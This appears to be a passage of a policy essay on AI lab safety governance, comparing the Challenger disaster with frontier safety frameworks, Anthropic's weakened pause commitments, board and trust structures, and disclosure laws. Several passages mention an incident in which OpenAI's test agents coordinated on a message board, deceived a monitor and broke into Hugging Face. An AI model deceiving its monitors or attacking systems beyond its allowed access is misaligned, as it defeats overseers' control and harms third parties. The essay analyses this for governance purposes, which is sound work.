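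The engineers were right about the cold but presented their case badly. They compared only the flights with damaged seals, which hid the link between cold and damage. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on every launch below 61°F (16°C), but on only 4 of the 21 launches at or above that temperature.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Challenger launch site, blamed particular managers. He had refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch, so another manager signed it. In *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), written with the historian James Hansen, he argues that NASA's managers pressed Thiokol to reverse its advice against launching and that Thiokol's executives gave in. The Rogers Commission similarly found that Thiokol's management had overruled its engineers to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials who made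 the final decision never learned of the engineers' original advice.

McDonald has a good argument that the culture could be resisted, because he and several engineers worked in it and still objected. Lund could have refused to change his vote, and NASA's managers could have told their superiors about the dispute. But as Vaughan points out, the engineers who objected that night had accepted damaged seals on earlier flights. McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch, because the procedure needed only a signature from Thiokol and someone else could provide it.

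The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA made much the same mistake as it had before Challenger, even though most of the managers were different and it had since changed some of its safety procedures.

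### What carries over to AI labs

Kroll and colleagues argue that the technology industry widely shares conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant rush work, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news". They recommend senior safety posts, clear records of who is responsible for what, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for habitual critics. They also warn that risk management can become a ritual that does nothing to reduce risk. They argue from parallels with other industries and do not measure how common these conditions are at the leading labs. The security researcher Johann Rehberger drew a more specific parallel in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), arguing that companies come to trust unreliable AI systems because nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

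OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face break-in partly resembles the Challenger case, because staff saw warning signs in May and June and the tests continued. But NASA's managers knew about the damaged seals and had accepted them, whereas the OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests had not understood what the agents' message board meant. That is closer to what Vaughan called structural secrecy, in which divisions and reporting lines keep people from fully understanding the significance of what their colleagues know. A more cautious executive would not have helped much if the warning never reached them in a form that made the danger clear.

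The Challenger engineers also had to show that the launch was unsafe, though they might have expected NASA to show that it was safe. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. This should help an employee who has a suspicion but no proof. It will help less if staff get used to rating alerts as less severe.

The stakes at a lab are far higher than in the experiments, but it is unclear whether this makes people behave better or worse. A researcher may resist temptation more firmly when lives are at risk, but may also own shares worth millions of dollars, a much greater temptation than $20 for a coin toss. The 2010 meta-analysis suggests that people behave better when harm is likely, close and widely condemned. Harm from one more hurried test is usually none of these, even if the worst outcome would be a catastrophe. NASA's managers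 did not delay the launch even though they were responsible for seven astronauts.

Many lab employees joined because they worry about AI, which might make them more careful than the participants in these studies. But concern for others does not always keep people honest. In one of Rahwan and colleagues' tests, bankers reported about as many winning tosses when the money would go to charity as when they could keep it. Someone who believes their lab's success will benefit the world may likewise feel justified in cutting corners to help it succeed.

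Labs work much faster than NASA did. More than four years passed between the first damage to a seal in flight and the loss of Challenger, but only about six weeks passed between when OpenAI first saw the message board and the break-in. Bad habits have less time to form at that speed, though staff who run tests every day can repeat a mistake many times in six weeks. Staff also have less time to investigate each warning before the next decision.

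AI labs also lack a long record of accidents to learn from. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", because safety procedures often come from past disasters. NASA's engineers could measure a burned seal to a fraction of a millimetre and compare it with a tested limit, and they still misjudged the danger. A lab that finds its agents deceiving a monitor has no comparable scale for how much deception is safe. Staff can therefore more easily accept a little more each time, and a colleague who objects will find it harder to show when they went too far.

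## Whether labs keep the safety rules they write for themselves

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA placed a formal restriction on shuttle launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. AI labs set their own limits in frontier safety frameworks, and they too can waive or rewrite them. By late 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the features they share.

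### How a framework works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, is a fairly detailed example. For weapons of mass destruction, it worked like this:

1. **Capability.** Anthropic named a dangerous ability, in this case helping people to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Threshold.** The danger level was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
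3. **Test.** Staff fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one they had fully tested. They had to show that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had.
4. **Safeguard.** Above the threshold, the model had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and criminals and most other attackers had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing its weights. Anthropic expected this to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security.
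5. **Decision.** The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and told the board before going ahead.

If the safeguards were not ready, the same two people could approve temporary measures that gave equal protection. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, though it expected to do so rarely. The two could also propose changes to the policy, but the board had to approve those changes. The chief executive, who is responsible for the company's sales, therefore helped to decide whether a model was safe enough to sell.

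### Why a lab would bind itself

A published rule can attract cautious researchers and reassure business customers. It may also persuade legislators that they don't need to pass a stricter law. Anthropic also wanted its own rules to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that busy teams could not keep putting them off.

These rewards have a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openly breaking a rule would cost a lab $2 billion in lost trust, while rewriting the rule beforehand would cost it $500 million. A lab that cared only about money would keep a safeguard costing $200 million, but it would rewrite a rule that required a six-month pause costing $20 billion. It would never openly break a rule, because rewriting the rule first would always be cheaper, so a clean compliance record would be little evidence of how much the rules restrained it.

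METR developed the idea of responsible scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described them as a first step that concerned labs could take by themselves, and predicted that voluntary commitments would not adequately contain the risks. Some laws, including California's SB 53, now require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What the scoring studies measure

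*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of the frameworks' wording. It scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who is in charge. Each company got a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and lost marks for phrases such as "we may consider".

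Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero.

The marks are low partly because the standard is high, since few young industries would do well if judged against nuclear power. But a company that matched the best company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

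The study covers only what companies promise, so a company can score well by promising a great deal and doing little of it. It can also earn marks for setting a threshold, even one that is far too high. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, but SaferAI published its reasons for every score so that others could check them.

Stelling and colleagues also report clear cases of broken promises. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published the frameworks they promised at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and tests), although it had committed to sharing its test results.

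*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those low scores are hard to interpret, because a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The study therefore measures disclosed compliance, which may overstate or understate what companies actually did.

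The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, publishes the broadest of these assessments. For its AI Safety Index, independent experts grade companies on more than 30 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Each grade combines very different indicators, and another panel might weigh them differently. The institute's campaigning is a reason to read the indicators as well as the grades.

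The assessments rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. Meta scores slightly higher in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework describes possible disasters in more detail and uses less discretionary wording. Google DeepMind does better in the index, which also counts research and published test results. A regulator who looked only at the frameworks would therefore judge the two labs differently from one who looked at what they did.

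### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic (2023) made an unusually clear promise in its first policy to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to make them safe. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The table shows how the promise changed.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What it could do if a rival was less careful |
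|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | When it could not put adequate safeguards in place, even temporary ones | Lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| From February 2026 | For its most capable models, when it was clearly ahead, or when its safeguards were weaker than those of uniformly careful rivals | Go ahead after publishing its reasons, with approval from the board and a separate trust if the comparison with rivals played a major part |

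In 2023 Anthropic considered whether other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own, and wrote that their existence "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. The October 2024 version of its policy contained a footnote that allowed something close to this excuse.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to keep out the best-resourced state hackers is now only a recommendation for the industry.

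The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it promises to delay as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. As in the 2013 race model, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and the promises don't require a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may still choose to pause in other cases.

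In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that must explain why the company thinks its models' benefits justify their risks. METR has since reviewed part of one of these reports.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' reply

Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful lab stops alone, the labs that continue may be less careful. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

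Anthropic (2026) gave several further reasons. The thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the danger was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone, since RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect model weights from the most capable state hackers.

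Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A lab that loses nothing by admitting a danger may describe it more honestly, but it also has less reason to prevent it.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they accept that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. They also argue that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company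 closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless.

Anthropic reserved the right to change its policy from the beginning, and it followed its own procedure when it did. But the critics are right that a promise to stop when stopping is expensive is worth little if the company can withdraw it once the expense becomes clear. People who joined or supported Anthropic because of the 2023 wording have a fair complaint, even if every later argument for changing it was sincere.

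### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

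Google DeepMind's exception was broader. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company said its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and it attached no conditions like OpenAI's. The company has since revised the framework twice, most recently in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

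The argument for these exceptions is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model may add little danger. The argument fails for accidents a lab causes itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same however careless other labs were. A sensible exception would cover only dangers that a rival has already made widespread, but Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's clause did not have this limit.

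One lab's use of such an exception can also trigger another's. If one lab lowers its safeguards, a second can cite the first and a third can cite both, until all of them have weakened their rules without breaking them. A Chinese release could start this process as easily as an American one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangers such as self-replication but has not published the results, so an American lab could easily claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were not comparable to its own.

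### When labs held back

Labs have sometimes delayed or restricted models to their own disadvantage. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took a large lead with the public. Anthropic had given up the chance to be first, though it could not have known how much that would matter.

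OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work. That work also made the model more useful, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice for safety. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model with downloadable weights for more safety tests, because a company cannot recall weights once people have copied them. OpenAI released it about three weeks later than planned.

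In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new Claude Opus 4 model had reached the weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This is the best example of a lab following its written rule when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic released the model and later said the burden of the safeguards had been reasonable.

In April 2026, Anthropic adopted a more expensive restriction by offering its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Scarce computing power may have made this decision easier, and the publicity was good for the company, but Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. Its framework did not require the restriction, because the February rewrite had removed all mention of cyberattacks.

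So no published rule required most of these expensive decisions. They support the view that people inside a lab can choose restraint under commercial pressure. They also suggest that written rules work best for safeguards a lab can afford, because the rules make them routine. There may be other cases, since a lab that abandons a dangerous model has little reason to announce it.

### Values, incentives or new knowledge

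A lab that changes a promise may have learned something, given in to competition or stopped caring about safety. If it has learned something, we would expect it to tighten some rules and loosen others, and to give reasons it could not have given before. If competition is responsible, we would expect labs with different leaders to loosen similar rules, especially expensive ones that are about to take effect. A lab that has stopped caring will also neglect promises that take almost no money or effort to keep.

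Anthropic has clearly learned some things. In 2024 it admitted to several small breaches of its first policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It has also added thresholds, including one for models that can speed up AI research. It probably also learned how hard biological tests are to interpret.

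Competition was not a new consideration, since Anthropic had thought about careless rivals in 2023 and decided that they did not excuse it from its own rules. The timing of its rule changes also fits the incentive explanation. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the next level of danger before training models at the current one, although it added some higher thresholds at the same time. On 14 May it increased the kinds of insider whose thefts its stricter security standard did not have to stop, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people misusing the model, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. That may be correct, but the conclusion also suited Anthropic, because it made the standard easier to meet just before a launch.

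Something similar happened on 10 February 2026, when Anthropic concluded that its latest model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, the rewrite of its safety rules replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had contained the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic was already publishing reports on much the same subject, so the change spared it less work than one might assume from the timing.

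Between October 2024 and April 2025, the three leading labs, despite having different leaders, also added exceptions to their safety rules for cases where a rival is careless. Imitation could explain some of this, but the similar changes and the timing at Anthropic together make competition the best explanation for the weaker promises about pausing.

xAI is different. Publishing a model card costs very little, so competition is a poor excuse for releasing Grok 4 without one. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework contained specific danger thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version, published a month after the model's release, had no such thresholds. This looks more like indifference, or at least a low priority for safety, though xAI's internal discussions might show another reason.

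Dated internal documents would be the best evidence on all these cases. If Anthropic's staff were proposing the insider exclusion long before anyone had set a launch date, the timing would matter much less. It would also help to see how a lab acts when the pressure eases. Anthropic says it would delay a highly capable model if it were clearly ahead. If it is clearly ahead and releases such a model without a strong case that it is safe, it can't blame its rivals.

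## Whether boards, trusts and charters can restrain a lab

Anthropic needed its board's approval to rewrite its safety rules, so the directors must have agreed to weaken the promise to pause. They may have had good reasons, but a board restrains a lab only if it sometimes refuses what the chief executive wants and the refusal stands.

### Who can overrule a chief executive

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board can dismiss the chief executive or forbid a launch. A public benefit corporation works the same way, but its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In some companies, a nonprofit or a trust, rather than the shareholders, chooses the directors.

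| Type of company | Who can overrule the chief executive | Who can sue if the directors ignore the public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The board, which shareholders elect | Nobody, since there is no such purpose, though shareholders can sue over harm to the company |
| Public benefit corporation | The board, which shareholders elect | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Company controlled by a nonprofit | The board, which the nonprofit can replace | The state attorney general, or the nonprofit's own directors |
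| Company whose directors a trust chooses | The board, most of which the trust can replace | Whoever has that right under the trust's terms and the company's legal form |

Shareholders can sue even an ordinary board for ignoring safety. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But the suit was over harm to Boeing, so shareholders would have little basis for such a suit if an accident hurt only outsiders and cost the company nothing.

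OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations in Delaware, where only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance profit and purpose. To sue, they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, 2026), so suing then would have required a stake of about $19 billion. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November, a stake of $2 million has been enough.

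Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win, because judges uphold almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that the legal form mainly protects a board from angry investors when the board puts safety ahead of profit. The form does little to make directors careful.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the state attorney general protects its purpose on the public's behalf. Donors usually cannot sue unless they attached conditions to their gifts. By contrast, when Anthropic created its trust in 2023, it gave the right to enforce the trust's terms to itself and to groups of large, long-standing shareholders. People whom its models might harm do not have that right.

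### OpenAI's capped profits and the dismissal of Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that capped investors' profits. The first investors could get back at most 100 times their money. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on that board. Employees held stakes that worked much like shares, so they too had a lot to gain from the company's growth.

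On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them but gave no examples.

Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' stakes to investors that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to run a new research group. The same day, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever had changed his mind and also signed. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and only one of the directors who had removed him, D'Angelo, stayed on the board.

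The letter is poor evidence of what OpenAI's staff thought of Altman, because signing was sensible even for those who had doubts about him. Employees who expected most of their colleagues to leave would also expect OpenAI's shares to be worth little, whether or not they signed. Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave without losing a salary.

### Whether the board was weak or clumsy

These events could mean either that a board's legal power fails once investors and staff oppose it, or that these directors used their power badly and a better-prepared board would have won.

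There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI's board handled its dismissal of Sam Altman badly. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal for the new board, found that the directors had acted within their authority but in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors named two interim chief executives in three days. Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of them, blamed the rush on the board's inexperience when he testified in 2025.

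Toner later said the directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. If she was right, this is a partial defence, because Altman's power was one cause of the mistakes and a slower process might have failed sooner.

At Uber, by comparison, several large investors demanded in 2017 that the founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign, and he did. More than 1,000 employees then signed a petition for his return, but he did not get his job back. The signers were a much smaller share of the staff than at OpenAI, and nobody had offered to hire them all. Still, the comparison suggests that a board's ability to remove a popular founder depends largely on whether the investors agree. Better preparation would probably have helped OpenAI's directors, but they would still have needed to win over Microsoft or a good part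 of the staff.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Nobody has seen how a lab's staff would react if directors showed them evidence of a specific danger. Directors can also take less drastic steps than dismissing the chief executive, such as delaying one model by three months, which would cost employees some money but would not make them fear for the whole company.

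### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to remove the profit caps and turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It could not easily do this without the cooperation of the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, because they protect charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring that took effect that October removed the caps and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company.

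The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
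- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board.

The condition on directors' duties goes well beyond the usual law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance competing interests. The last two conditions address the more practical problem that most of the Foundation's directors also help to run the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and can observe the company's board but not vote on it.

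Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, went to court to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed a charity to enrich themselves. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to donors. Musk could afford any lawyer, so his defeat suggests that private lawsuits are an unreliable way to protect a nonprofit's purpose, though he was an unusual donor because he owned a rival lab.

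### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, a power it acquired in stages. The trust has places for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of an appointment.

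The trust has used this power slowly. It elected Jay Kreps in May 2024, Reed Hastings a year later, and Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in early 2026. Those four gave it a majority for the first time, but Kreps resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three who were not: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie, so for about five months Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split the board this way. Outsiders don't know whether such a vote took place, but the trust did not guard its power very closely by leaving the deciding seat empty for that long.

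The trustees also have little direct say over the company's work. Anthropic told investors that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees mostly have to work through the directors they choose, with two partial exceptions. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under the 2026 safety policy, the trust must also approve any decision to go ahead that rests largely on a comparison with rivals.

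It is less clear who would stop an ordinary release that looked dangerous. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions.

Only one of the five original trustees remains, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Christiano, an original trustee who did make a career in AI safety, now oversees OpenAI.

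The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. But a rule against owning shares does not make trustees financially independent if they can later take well-paid jobs at the company they oversee. Banning trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be an easy improvement.

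### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic gave its new shareholders, who might want faster releases, almost no power to push for them.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). Those matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Outside investors used to elect one of the three. The founders had no extra votes before, as The Information noted in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no votes.

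The founders' votes far exceed their ownership. From the share counts that Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives, the seven own about 10% of the company between them, and each has pledged to give away 80% of that. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. It disappears once fewer than three founders have been left in the group for 90 days. The board will then move to staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

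So the listing made Anthropic's behaviour depend more on the values of seven people. The effect on safety depends on whether they stay careful, and public shareholders cannot replace them if they do not.

It also complicated the trust's position. Nasdaq normally expects an independent committee to nominate directors, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder or group controls. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. That committee can reject the trust's choice of director for one of the trust's four seats, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and let employees decide by a vote. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust would have chosen only three of the seven directors. Anthropic's employees therefore have a legal way to block the trust on the seat that decides the majority, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten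 to quit to overturn a decision by their board. This may protect the company from foolish trustees, but trustees who were right could also lose a fight with a popular chief executive.

Shareholders without votes can still sell their shares, which lowers the price. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to 'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite' (Dina, 2026). Employees can now see from the daily share price how much investors think a delay would cost them.

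A stock market listing may also discourage a lab from talking about danger. In October Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei that he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product could lead to their extinction (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus already plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers tend to write prospectuses cautiously, so changes in Amodei's own essays and interviews will be a better test.

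### Labs under one owner

No outside trust or nonprofit oversees Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control its parent company, Alphabet, with just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, has about 60% of its votes, so he can replace any director who opposes him. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but dropped that status within about a year, and in February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, which he also controls.

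These owners could delay a model for a year and no shareholder could outvote them. Yet all three of their labs got lower grades than OpenAI and Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. This suggests that being able to outvote shareholders is not enough to make a lab careful. But three companies are too few to prove much, and the owners still face competition from other labs.

### Changing the structure

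The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI because it wanted something from them. They have no comparable leverage over Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which did not begin as charities. The conditions on OpenAI have some force, and California has shown it is willing to take the company to court by suing over the Hugging Face break-in. But a state can enforce a condition only if it learns of a breach, and Aprill points out that companies like OpenAI do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Regular reports to the attorneys general on what the safety committee reviewed and decided would help. To reach the other labs, legislators would have to write similar duties into law.

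A safety committee that can halt a release has an advantage over a board that can only threaten to dismiss someone, because it can stop a model without firing anyone. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that he could not say whether it had ever halted a release. If the committee has never used its power, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no need to or did not dare. The break-in also happened during internal testing, before there was any release to halt. A stronger committee would have explicit power over training and testing, and its own staff to monitor them.

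Internal auditors could help a board restrain a lab. They are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Jonas Schuett argued in *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that they could uncover weak risk management and give directors information independent of senior executives. In 2002 internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom, led by Cynthia Cooper, found $3.8 billion of false accounting. The finance chief asked them to postpone their work, but they took the matter to the board's audit committee, and the company fired him.

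An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 would only have needed to ask why the company monitored its public products more closely than its internal tests of hacking ability, not to predict the attack on Hugging Face. However, few auditors understand how labs train models, and a board can ignore an auditor's reports. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, does not, though that rule would be easy to change.

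Boards can also tie executives' pay to safety, but a poor measure can make safety worse. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, still described 2010 as its best year for safety and paid its executives safety bonuses, because its formula relied heavily on how often incidents happened. After a public outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. A lab that rewarded low incident counts would also give managers a reason not to report incidents. It would do better to reward a measure that managers cannot improve by failing to report incidents, such as the share of test runs monitored live.

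The size of a safety bonus matters as well. Before the listing, Reuters expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which would make each Anthropic founder's shares worth roughly $21 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $43 million, even counting only the fifth of their shares they plan to keep. A $5 million annual safety bonus would hardly affect a decision about a delay that investors disliked. Requiring executives to hold their shares for years and forfeit a large part of them after a serious safety failure would make more difference, because they would stand to lose more as the company became more valuable.

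## What disclosure and incident-reporting laws change

Disclosure laws make it illegal for a lab to hide certain incidents, whatever its bonuses reward. They also let a government enforce the safety rules a lab writes for itself. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Similar duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

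### How a promise becomes a legal risk

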